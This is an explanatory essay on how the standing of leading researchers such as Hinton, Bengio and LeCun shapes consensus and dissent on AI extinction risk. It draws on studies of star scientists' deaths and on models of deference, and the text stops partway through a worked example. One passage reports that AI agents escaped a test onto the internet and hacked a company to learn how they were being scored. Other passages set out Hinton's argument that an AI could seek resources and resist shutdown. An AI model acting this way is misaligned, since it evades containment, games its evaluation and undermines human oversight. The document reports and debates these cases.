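# How the authority of leading researchers shapes consensus and dissent on AI risk

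## Who speaks with authority on AI risk, and what they disagree about

Computer scientists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning that it could one day cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. For years the argument stayed mostly among specialists, but in 2026 it reached senators, investors and television audiences. Few of these people can check the technical claims for themselves, but they can see who is making them.

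Some of the most honoured people in the field think the danger is real and close, while others with comparable honours think it is science fiction. Both groups have authority, meaning that people may accept their judgement or follow their direction because of who they are. Relying on authority is often sensible, as most patients do when they take their doctor's word about a drug. It is harder when the authorities contradict each other about an event that has never happened. These researchers' standing might help people reach a sound view sooner, but it might also protect a weak view, whether alarming or reassuring, from the people who could expose it.

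### Where the authority comes from

An eminent scientist here means one of the few researchers at the top of a field by citations, prizes, funding or office. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun qualify by almost any of these measures. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. In deep learning, a network of many layers of simple units learns from examples by adjusting the connections between them. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems work this way, and journalists often call the three men the "godfathers" of AI. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and has since founded a company, AMI Labs.

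The committees behind these prizes judged work on neural networks, not forecasts of where neural networks would lead. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all hold the Turing Award for the same body of work, but LeCun rejects what the other two believe about extinction, so an outsider cannot use the award to decide whom to trust.

Researchers also gain authority from posts at the leading AI laboratories. Evan Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Paul Christiano used to run alignment research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. People in such posts can see models and test results that outsiders cannot, but their employers also have products to sell.

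Another source of authority is standing within the alignment community. Eliezer Yudkowsky has no university degree and none of the field's major prizes, but he was writing about the alignment problem in the early 2000s, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and drew many of the people who now work on the problem into it. Christiano and Hubinger also have this standing, for their technical work. It carries less weight with readers who have never heard of the community, who have little reason to care what Yudkowsky thinks but already know what a Nobel laureate is.

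How far this authority should extend is also disputed. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended him against personal attacks but pointed out that Coxon could testify to what people in the laboratories believe, but that other parts of his warning lay outside his expertise. This distinction is just as useful for assessing what laureates say, but Marcus complained that the media rarely make it.

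### Four positions

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a debate among many competing voices and ideologies, although news coverage often suggests there are two sides. Four positions cover most of the best-known participants' views.

Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky believe that extinction is a serious possibility, and possibly a near one. Hinton's main reason is that a capable system given a goal will work out subgoals, or intermediate steps towards it. Some of these, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, help with almost any goal, and people can get in the way of them. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported Hinton's worry that a system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody involved has bad intentions. The argument assumes that the system is more capable than the people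 trying to stop it, and that its developers have failed to make human welfare one of its overriding aims. When Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked Hinton that November whether AI might exterminate mankind, Hinton saw "a significant chance of that", but added that people could still do a lot to prevent it.

Bengio came to a similar view in 2023, the same year as Hinton. In November 2026 he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers". A month earlier, he and Hinton had signed a letter with about 400 scientists, asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Yudkowsky goes further than either. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025, argues that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build superintelligence,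 meaning AI far more capable than any human.

People in this camp often express their worry as a p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several: 10 to 20% from Hinton, as high as 20% from Elon Musk, 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and over 10% from Hubinger. Most of these figures aren't comparable, so averaging them would be meaningless. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, Hinton about the coming decades, and Amodei about things going "really, really badly", which may or may not include extinction. Christiano's statement is conditional. If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

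They have also provoked the most direct attack on authority in the dispute. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. According to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of the quarrel, he added that a figure does not become scientific because a scientist gave it. 澎湃新闻's *我爱辛顿，但我恨他的预测”，黄仁勋驳斥辛顿* (2026) reports his complaint more fully: the figure is one famous man's intuition, and presenting it as authoritative badly distorts what the public believes. In Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026), Hinton replies that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

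Huang is right that no dataset or model yields the number, and Hinton more or less concedes this. The bus comparison also assumes the point in dispute, since a passenger would want to know whether the 10% came from crash records or a hunch. But the lack of a calculation does not make the risk zero, and Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, offered no calculation of his own.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline combines two answers, since his "zero concerns" were about recent incidents of AI agents escaping their limits. He gave his reasons at a forum in Seoul on 12 October, which 박 (2026) covered for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, lacks a grasp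 of the physical world and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know. He also argued that progress comes gradually, in many areas, so no all-powerful system will appear overnight, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

Part of this argument does not address Hinton's concern, which is about systems that do not exist yet, but the claim about gradual progress does. If dangerous abilities arrive slowly, engineers can find and fix failures while they are still small, as they did with aircraft. Hinton replies that a takeover allows no second chance. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether small failures come before a takeover and whether anyone can fix them in time.

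In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and are "normal" in their sense. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, and think the harms come from what people and organisations do with it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

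Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised their position in public, which happens too rarely in this debate. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, trusted companies to take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. They still think the best approach is to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and to build defences against each.

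Timnit Gebru objects to the subject of the debate itself. She is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award, sometimes called the "alternative Nobel". In a 1 October interview with Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she called the extinction claims overblown. She argued that executives market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when the public should be discussing faulty and unreliable systems. Meanwhile, she said, they lobby to police themselves and avoid liability under existing law. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, similarly argues that AI already does harm and that the constant focus on the end of the world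 has made matters worse.

The argument about motive has some force against Amodei or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but less against Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely and has now signed a letter asking for outside supervision. LeCun agrees with Gebru that the fears are overblown, but he doesn't accept the marketing theory. He calls executives' warnings that AI can kill us all "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Even if every warning were self-serving, the danger could still be real.

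One incident shows that this disagreement depends little on the bare facts, since the researchers mostly kept the views they already held. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was scoring them. Hinton, commenting on rogue agents, said people had dismissed such things as science fiction a few years ago, "and it's all happened". LeCun saw agents doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" inside insecure enclosures. Kapoor and Narayanan considered it mainly a security failure. They also thought it supported their expectation that bad behaviour would be discovered while agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding what they had done. They did, however, change their minds about the companies.

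### Who counts as a dissenter

Two research communities account for much of the disagreement about AI risk. AI safety researchers focus on loss of control and catastrophe, while AI ethics researchers focus on bias, accountability and harms that are happening now. Each community has its own leading figures, and a person can be eminent in one but have little influence in the other.

People use the words "consensus" and "dissent" loosely. Consensus is wide agreement among the qualified people in a field. A claim that such agreement exists may be false, even when a famous person makes it, but surveys can test it. Dissent is a reasoned public challenge to the prevailing view in a community, so whether someone is a dissenter depends on the community.

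Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), the company fired her for writing a paper on the costs and biases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Google said she had resigned. She was a dissenter inside the company, but she is also one of the people whose judgement others follow in AI ethics. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), she described the wider field as "corporate-driven and sloppy".

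Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and emeritus professor at Berkeley, regards superintelligence as a science-fiction term. He is the most influential computer scientist by one ranking in the journal *Science*. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, presents him as a dissenter, because alarm had become the dominant discourse "in just a few weeks". His view may well be unusual among the staff of the big laboratories. But Jordan maintains that the fear is not common among researchers, and Kapoor and Narayanan report that most of the technology world outside AI attributed the summer's incidents to negligence, much as he does, which puts him close to the majority there.

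Jordan also questions Hinton's credentials, objecting that Hinton has never created a company offering real services to real people. This objection is about who gets to speak, and it sets a test of authority that favours engineers over theorists. Hinton could, with as much justification, propose a test that favoured him. Jordan's other objection, that no step in Hinton's argument for superintelligence is credible, is about the argument itself, and Hinton's supporters can answer it.

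### Speeding a view up, or locking it in

One hypothesis is that authority helps a view gain acceptance faster. Researchers cannot read everything, and they usually ignore a strange claim from an unknown author, but they will look at the same claim if it comes from Hinton. If the claim is sound, the field saves years. If LeCun is right instead, his standing helps by cutting a panic short.

The other hypothesis is entrenchment, in which a view survives because challengers are deterred, unfunded or unread rather than because it won the argument. A junior researcher who finds the subgoal argument weak may keep quiet in a laboratory whose senior people believe it, and one who takes it seriously may keep quiet in a department that finds it embarrassing. Gebru's departure from Google suggests that challengers can lose their jobs, though in her case the pressure came from an employer rather than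 a rival scientist.

The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart because they predict much the same visible history. Suppose that by 2030 most AI researchers agree with Hinton. Perhaps they would have agreed by 2035 anyway as evidence accumulated, or perhaps they would never have agreed, and his reputation sustained support for a poor argument by discouraging opposition. In both cases, a famous researcher issues a warning and his colleagues come to share it. Nobody can see how the field would have developed without him, which is what we would need to know to tell the cases apart. The same problem would arise if the field instead followed LeCun and settled on reassurance. Both hypotheses could also be true of the same person, who might speed up acceptance of a good idea at forty and block its successor at seventy.

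Timing also doesn't settle whether eminent researchers lead opinion. Hinton was already putting the risk at about 10% in 2023, but the sudden change in public discussion came in September 2026, after a summer of incidents and a resignation post from a researcher most people had never heard of. Maybe events matter more than eminence, or maybe three years of warnings from someone as eminent as Hinton had made people ready to believe a lesser-known researcher. Eminent researchers also respond to the same evidence as everyone else, so their colleagues may come to agree with them without either side following the other.

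A better test would need an eminent researcher to leave a field suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. Early deaths come closest to this, and economists have used them to study other sciences.

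## What happens to a field when an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because it convinces those opponents. This is Planck's principle, which people usually shorten to "science advances one funeral at a time". If it holds for AI risk, whichever view is wrong could persist for as long as its most famous proponents are alive.

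The principle combines two claims, that older scientists may cling to what they learned when they were young and that eminent scientists of any age may deter challengers simply by being present in their field. Researchers have tested both, and the evidence for the second is much stronger.

### A study of 452 deaths

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the claim about standing. It examined 12,935 elite academic life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession. Each had exceptional grants, citations or patents, belonged to a national academy, or had won one of several awards for promising researchers. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while they were still publishing or winning grants. On average, they died at 61, after publishing about 138 papers and receiving about $16.6 million from the National Institutes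 of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

A star may retire or change topic because the field is running out of new ideas, but a fatal heart attack is unrelated to the state of the field. Of the 452 scientists, 185 died suddenly, and the main results hold both for them and for those who died after a long illness.

Azoulay and colleagues defined a star's field by topic rather than by citation or co-authorship, because they wanted to see whether those links changed after a death. They used an algorithm from PubMed, the public index of biomedical papers, that finds similar papers from the words in their titles and abstracts and from keywords that professional indexers assign. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, the algorithm returned a cluster of related papers by any author, and the researchers treated each cluster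 as one subfield.

Ira Herskowitz, an eminent biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died in 2003, had 12 such papers. One of them, a 1998 article in *Science* on how budding yeast forms spores, had 72 related papers in PubMed. The subfields are therefore very narrow, averaging about 76 papers each at the time of a scientist's death.

For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues looked for similar papers by stars who were still alive. Each match had to come from the same journal and year, have similar numbers of authors and citations, and have a star within five years of the deceased star's age. One match for the yeast article was a paper on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The study compared 3,076 subfields that had lost their star with 31,142 controls. It assumes that the subfields that lost a star would otherwise have developed like the controls. This can't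 be proved, but the two groups had developed similarly before the deaths.

The study then used this equation, where *y* is the number of papers in subfield *i* in year *t*:

$$E[y_{it}] = \exp\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{AFTER}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{AFTER}_{it}\times\text{TREAT}_i + f(\text{age}_{it}) + \delta_t + \gamma_i\big)$$

The left-hand side is the expected number of papers. On the right, β₀ sets the overall level. AFTER is 0 through the year of the star's death and 1 afterward. Control subfields lost no star, so each uses the death date of its matched subfield, and β₁ captures any change common to both groups around that date. TREAT is 1 for subfields that lost a star and 0 for controls. AFTER × TREAT is therefore 1 only in a subfield whose star has died, and its coefficient, β₂, is the effect of the death.

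The other terms control for rival explanations. Topics tend to grow and then fade, so f(age) adjusts for the subfield's age. The year effects, δ, account for the growth of the scientific literature. The subfield effects, γ, account for permanent features of a subfield, such as a need for costly equipment. Because the model is exponential, effects multiply rather than add, and a coefficient of β₂ means a change of 100 × (e^β₂ − 1) per cent.

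After a star's death, papers by collaborators (anyone who had ever co-written a paper with the star) fell by 20.7% relative to the controls (β₂ = −0.232). The count excluded the star's own papers, so the fall is not just the dead scientist's missing output. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6% (β₂ = 0.082). NIH grants followed the same pattern. Both effects grew over time, and after five years the rise was large enough to offset the fall.

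The 8.6% rise is small in absolute terms. Non-collaborators published about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so the increase amounts to roughly one extra paper every three or four years. An average star had about seven subfields, so each death was followed by about two extra papers a year across them. The margin of error is also wide, from about 2.5% to 15%.

The extra papers were unusually influential, however. Azoulay and colleagues ranked non-collaborators' papers by how many citations they eventually received, compared with all papers from the same year:

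| Citation rank of the paper | β₂ | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −0.028 | −2.8% (could be chance) |
| Second quarter | 0.008 | +0.8% (could be chance) |
| Third quarter | 0.031 | +3.1% (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 0.125 | +13.3% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 0.232 | +26.1% |
| Top 1% | 0.320 | +37.7% |

The figure for the top 1% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 61%, but the steady increase up the table is hard to attribute to chance. It suggests that while the stars were alive, their subfields were missing good work, not just a greater volume of work. However, citations measure attention, and a highly cited paper can still be wrong.

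### The newcomers

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They were mostly established scientists who had been working on something else. Azoulay and colleagues had half expected the star's rivals to take over.

The number of newcomers' papers close in topic to the star's own work rose by about 10%, while the number of more distant ones hardly changed. But the newcomers drew on different literature. Papers that cited nothing from inside the subfield rose by 13.7%, while those that did cite it showed no increase. Papers that never cited the star rose by 16.4%, about twice as much as those that did. The newcomers also relied more on recent research.

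Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the newcomers overturned what the subfields believed. They used an index of disruption, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper together with the work it built on or cite the paper alone. By this measure, the new papers added to existing ideas more than they replaced them. The stars' presence seems to have affected which methods people tried on a problem, a milder effect than protecting a false theory.

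### Why outsiders had stayed away

Researchers may naturally suspect that star scientists had been blocking their competitors. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman said this idea is appealing when a journal has just rejected your paper: "It's very comforting to imagine there's some evildoer behind the scenes."

The stars in the study rarely had the means to keep outsiders out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Excluding them barely changes the results. Azoulay and colleagues think deterrence is a more likely explanation. An outsider choosing a project may decide that challenging the leading figure is not worth the trouble, even if nobody tries to keep them out.

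If this is right, papers by non-collaborators should increase most after the most eminent stars die, and they did. They rose by 13.3% after the death of a star with more citations than most, but by only 3.7% for the other stars, which could be chance. The difference was even larger when stars were compared by grant money, with rises of 17.6% for the better-funded stars and 1.4% for the rest.

Some stars' collaborators also seem to have kept outsiders away after the death. In this part of the study, which covers only the more highly cited stars, newcomers' papers rose by 14.3% where relatively few of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels, but there was no such rise where more of them had. Newcomers were also scarcer where collaborators wrote many editorials or held much of the subfield's funding, and where the subfield's researchers mostly wrote papers with each other.

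These splits show only correlations. Although the deaths are more or less random, eminence and powerful friends are not, so a subfield with a very famous star may differ from others in ways unrelated to fear. Several of the differences are also small enough to be chance. Deterrence is the explanation that remains once direct control looks unlikely, and nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away.

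Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. For older stars it was small and uncertain, perhaps because their influence had already begun to weaken. The deterrent does not seem to grow with age, which does not fit the usual picture of the stubborn old professor.

Azoulay describes something milder than gatekeeping (control over who gets money, publication, jobs or a hearing). He says in Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds* that setting a field's agenda is one of the rewards of science, and that people do extraordinary things in the hope of earning it. Once they have earned it, he says, "maybe they tend to discount 'foreign' ideas too quickly and for too long". His co-author Joshua Graff Zivin said in Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, "We are NOT saying that stars are bad for science."

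Azoulay and colleagues' data do not show whether science as a whole benefits when a star dies. The newcomers did not publish more in total afterward, so their extra papers in the star's subfield must have replaced work they would have done elsewhere, and nobody knows what that work would have produced. The subfields that gained most were those where the star's work had already been losing momentum, so we can infer little from them about the star's earlier career. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may even help a young field by letting researchers settle on shared methods before they argue about the foundations.

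Azoulay and colleagues changed the tone of their conclusion between versions of the paper. In a July 2015 draft, they answered the question in the title with "Sort of." In the 2018 revision of the working paper, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin concluded that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They left this judgement out of the published article's abstract, and at the end of the article they declined to draw policy conclusions. Declining to draw them seems right, since the study measures who enters a subfield and not whether the world is better off.

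### What the stars' colleagues lost

An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010), followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly. The collaborators' output, weighted by journal prestige, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. This is smaller than the 20.7% fall in collaborators' papers in the star's subfields, but it covers everything they published. Some collaborators probably moved to other topics as well as slowing down.

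A star scientist can help colleagues by supplying ideas or by using influence to get them favours. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang looked for signs of such influence and found little evidence of it. After a star's death, collaborators lost no more if the star, or people close to the star, had sat on NIH panels. The star's former trainees might have expected the most favours, but they did not suffer more than other collaborators.

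Similarity of topic mattered much more. Output fell by 12.2% among the quarter of collaborators whose work most resembled the star's. Working at the same institution as the star made no difference. Output fell more for collaborators of highly cited stars, but not for those of exceptionally well-funded stars. The most likely explanation is that collaborators lost a source of ideas, although the tests couldn't rule out that stars had influenced journal editors on their friends' behalf.

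The two studies are compatible. While they lived, the eminent scientists made the people around them more productive and seem to have kept others out of their fields. Both effects come from the same position, so a scientist can speed up a field in some ways while holding it back in others. A well-known AI researcher, whether right or wrong about risk, could likewise give allies useful ideas while putting off critics who would have found the mistakes in them.

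### Do older scientists resist new ideas?

Planck's claim about age has held up poorly. In a classic 1978 test, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond examined how scientists received the theory of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. If Planck was right, younger scientists should have accepted the theory while older ones resisted it, but age was only a minor factor. Azoulay and colleagues cite this study and two later ones when they say that the idea has found little support "whenever it has been put to the test".

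Geology fits Planck's principle even less well. When the theory of plate tectonics arrived, older geologists accepted it more readily than younger ones. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* suggests that the older geologists had safer jobs and could risk an unorthodox opinion. It also cites a review of quantitative studies that found the evidence for Planck's principle "generally mixed".

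Part of the confusion is that scientists' work does change with age, even if their willingness to accept a new theory does not. According to *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008), professors cite increasingly recent literature until they are about 40, and increasingly old literature after that. This could be a sign of resistance, but a professor can also cite a trusted old paper while accepting a new theory.

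Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, used the records of 3 million scientists to ask whether such a decline is inevitable. They measured how fast each scientist moves into new fields by the exponent β in F ~ N^β, where N is the number of papers published so far and F is the number of fields those papers have touched. (This β is unrelated to the ones above.) Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72, while a specialist physicist had 0.23.

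Among some 87,000 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing one of the most disruptive 5% of papers fell with age for everyone. But those who worked on the widest range of topics were about as disruptive late in their careers as the narrowest specialists were at the start. The scientists chose their own topics, so perhaps inventive people are simply more likely to work on many. Even so, a researcher's age on its own is a poor guide to how open they are.

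None of these studies contradicts the study of the 452 deaths. Planck was writing about discoveries that remake a science, while Azoulay and colleagues studied ordinary research within a settled framework, where they think a star's influence matters most. A revolutionary theory with strong evidence is hard to ignore, even for scientists who dislike it. Ordinary questions often have no decisive result, so it matters more who is asking them.

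AI risk falls awkwardly between the two. The claim that AI could end humanity is as sweeping as the claims of any scientific revolution, but no decisive experiment exists to force the losing side to concede. If the pattern from medicine holds, researchers' standing could greatly influence the dispute.

### From medicine to AI

The pattern may not hold in AI. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and two of their examples sound a lot like AI. In fields that need expensive, specialised equipment, the rules about who may use it probably favour insiders, who would take over when a star scientist dies. In industrial research, companies choose approaches partly by what the market rewards, which may leave less room for deference to eminent researchers. New ideas may spread more easily in fields where people work alone or in very small groups.

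Some kinds of research on AI risk are much easier for outsiders to enter than others. Training a leading model takes a data centre, and the company that owns the model decides who can work on it. If the head of its safety team died, the successor would most likely come from inside the company. Arguing about what a superintelligent system would want takes little more than time to think, so any philosopher can take part. Between these extremes, outsiders can run experiments on models that developers have released. Azoulay and colleagues looked separately at large clinical trials, the closest thing in their data to research that needs heavy equipment. The effects of an eminent scientist's death were similar in size there, but there were too few such subfields to be sure.

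The market is also a weak check on opinions about extinction. Customers notice if a chatbot gives poor answers, and its developer may drop the method behind them, no matter who championed it. But customers can't compare chatbots by their chances of taking over the world, so on this question deference to leading researchers could be as strong in a company as in a university.

AI's leading figures have more direct power over research than the medical stars had. Hardly any of the 452 stars held a post on a grant panel or at a journal shortly before they died. Hubinger leads a research team at Anthropic and LeCun has his own company, and people in such positions can decide what their staff work on. Direct blocking, which looked unimportant in medicine, might therefore matter more in AI, though nobody has measured it.

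AI also moves much faster than medicine, where newcomers took about five years to make up for what the collaborators no longer produced. ChatGPT did not exist five years before the end of 2026. New results might therefore undo a star's influence long before the star dies. But if Hinton and Bengio are right about the danger, even a short delay in accepting it could be too long to prevent a catastrophe, let alone the wait for LeCun's generation to retire. If LeCun is right that the alarm is unwarranted, a few years of it could produce laws that are hard to repeal.

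The best evidence from within AI concerns the rise of deep learning, which began to displace older statistical methods in 2013. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one or both of the field's two leading conferences in the decade before that year. For each year, they measured how similar a researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, and called this persistence.

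After 2013, persistence reduced researchers' influence. A persistence score ten points higher was associated with a fall of 1.8 percentile points in citations, compared with other papers at the same conference that year, and with about 0.28 more papers a year. The citation penalty was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Previously successful researchers and those in long-established teams changed direction more slowly.

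"Successful" here mostly means prolific. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence, while a rise of ten percentile points in a researcher's earlier citations was associated with an increase of only 0.15. Eminence, in the sense of being widely cited, therefore predicts very little about who adapted. Age explained it no better, since neither output nor citations clearly fell over the course of a career.

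Bao and colleagues contrast their findings with those on the deaths of eminent medical researchers. In their view, lower-status researchers gained room without anyone leaving, because the expertise that had made others successful lost its value. If that is right, a field can move on from its leading researchers while they are still alive and publishing. But Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. When they compared 926 matched pairs of researchers, one more persistent than the other, the difference in citations was only about one percentile point and could easily have been due to chance.

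Applying this to AI risk raises a further problem. Deep learning won because it worked, as anyone could see from its scores on standard tests, and researchers who ignored it were soon overtaken. There is no comparable test for Hinton's warnings or LeCun's reassurances, so a researcher could be wrong about extinction for decades and still be cited as often.

### When professors leave without dying

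Nobody seems to have studied sudden deaths among computer scientists, which would be a closer match to the medical studies. The finding that outsiders rise after a death also seems to come from a single dataset so far, since other economists who have used deaths this way mostly looked at collaborators. However, many AI professors have left universities for companies, and two economists, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, have studied what happened next.

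*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes work by Gofman and Jin, who found that 221 professors at North American universities took jobs in industry between 2004 and 2018. They also found that graduates of the affected universities founded fewer and weaker AI companies and raised less early funding. The loss was greatest at the top ten universities, for founders with doctorates, and in deep learning. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this as a chilling effect on future AI entrepreneurs.

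As with the medical stars' collaborators, the people who learned from an expert suffer when the expert goes. But this is almost no evidence about entrenchment, because Gofman and Jin counted start-ups rather than ideas, and the effect on university research was still an open question. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) likewise left to future work whether researchers change topics and co-authors when they move to industry.

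Even a perfect study of professors' moves to industry would be hard to compare with studies of scientists' deaths, because a professor who joins Google still has opinions and may become more famous. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* found that researchers in industry publish less than academics but receive twice as many citations on average. If the mere presence of a leading figure discourages challengers, moving to a richer employer won't remove the problem and could make it worse.

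### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about AI risk in 2023, when Hinton was 75 and Bengio 59. Both had spent their careers building the technology they now called dangerous. Planck did not expect prominent opponents of an idea to accept it later.

Hinton explained himself in a series of interviews that spring. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further off, and that he no longer believed this. For decades he had assumed that making neural networks more like the brain would make them better, but he had come to suspect that in some ways they already learned better than brains do. Large language models had far fewer connections than a human brain but contained much more knowledge than any one person. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share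 it almost at once, by copying the strengths of their connections. People have to explain things to each other, which takes much longer.

Bengio also changed his mind about timing. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. The abilities of ChatGPT and its successor had surprised him. He has also said that such a change is difficult because accepting the argument means questioning the value of your own work. This may partly explain why other successful researchers persist in their views, though it can't be established from citation records.

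Two of the most eminent people in the field publicly changed their minds, for reasons they could explain, when they were supposedly too old to be persuaded. This is good evidence against the strict version of Planck's principle. Like the older geologists, Hinton had little to fear for his career, especially after he left Google.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are well known because they were surprising, and nobody has counted the eminent researchers who looked at the same systems and kept their views. LeCun, who kept his, was 62 in the spring of 2023, older than Bengio and younger than Hinton, so age doesn't explain which of the three changed their minds.

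Changing their minds was also easier for Hinton and Bengio than it might seem. They had to admit that their theory had worked better than they expected, whereas Planck had in mind scientists who must admit that their own theory is wrong. Such an admission can be painful, as Bengio's remark suggests, but it doesn't invalidate their life's work as science. The change would have been harder for a researcher who had spent thirty years arguing that neural networks could never reason.

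It is not obvious that outsiders persuaded Hinton and Bengio. Yudkowsky had been making arguments about uncontrollable AI for some twenty years by then, but both men say the performance of new models changed their minds. Scientists ought to respond to evidence this way, but it also suggests that an argument from someone without standing may not become respectable until events support it, which could take a long time. Their change of mind also does not show that their new opinion is correct. Sceptics can reasonably reply that impressive chatbots are much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether it would want to harm anyone.

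Their conversion could also have an effect that a death never has. If a star's presence alone deters challengers, a star who changes sides will start to deter challengers to the new view. Before 2023, young researchers who took extinction seriously might have worried about looking foolish to Hinton, and those who think the risk is negligible may now have the same worry. Nobody has tested this, and the effect may be weaker than in medicine. Azoulay and colleagues defined each subfield around the work of a single star, while the argument about AI risk has famous people on both sides, so anyone who wants to contradict Hinton can cite LeCun.

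## How deference to a few people moves the belief of a group

A researcher who has never studied the arguments about extinction can adopt Hinton's opinion or LeCun's, and colleagues who respect that researcher may adopt it in turn. This is deference, which means relying on another person's judgement instead of, or in addition to, one's own. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how deference affects a group's beliefs. These models show how much influence one admired person gains from a given amount of deference, and when that influence leads the group to a wrong conclusion, but they can't establish how much AI researchers defer.

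### Averaging opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot published one of the simplest models in 1974. Each person starts with an opinion in the form of a number, such as a probability. In every round, people replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, which may include their own:

$$x(t+1) = T\,x(t)$$

Here *x(t)* is the list of everyone's opinions in round *t*, and *T* is a table of weights. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of attention that person *i* gives to person *j*. Each row adds up to 1, and the weights never change.

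If everyone pays attention to everyone else, directly or through intermediaries, the group nearly always ends up with a single opinion. One exception is two people who swap opinions forever. The final opinion is an average of the starting ones, weighted by each person's influence. A person's influence weight equals the sum of the weights of everyone who listens to them, each multiplied by the share of attention that listener gives them. A few influential listeners can therefore add more to a person's influence than many obscure ones.

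Suppose that ten researchers are estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, and one of them is a star. The other nine each give half their weight to the star and half to themselves. The star gives 0.9 to their own opinion and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the nine colleagues. If *s* is the star's influence weight, the colleagues' combined weight is 1 − *s*, and so

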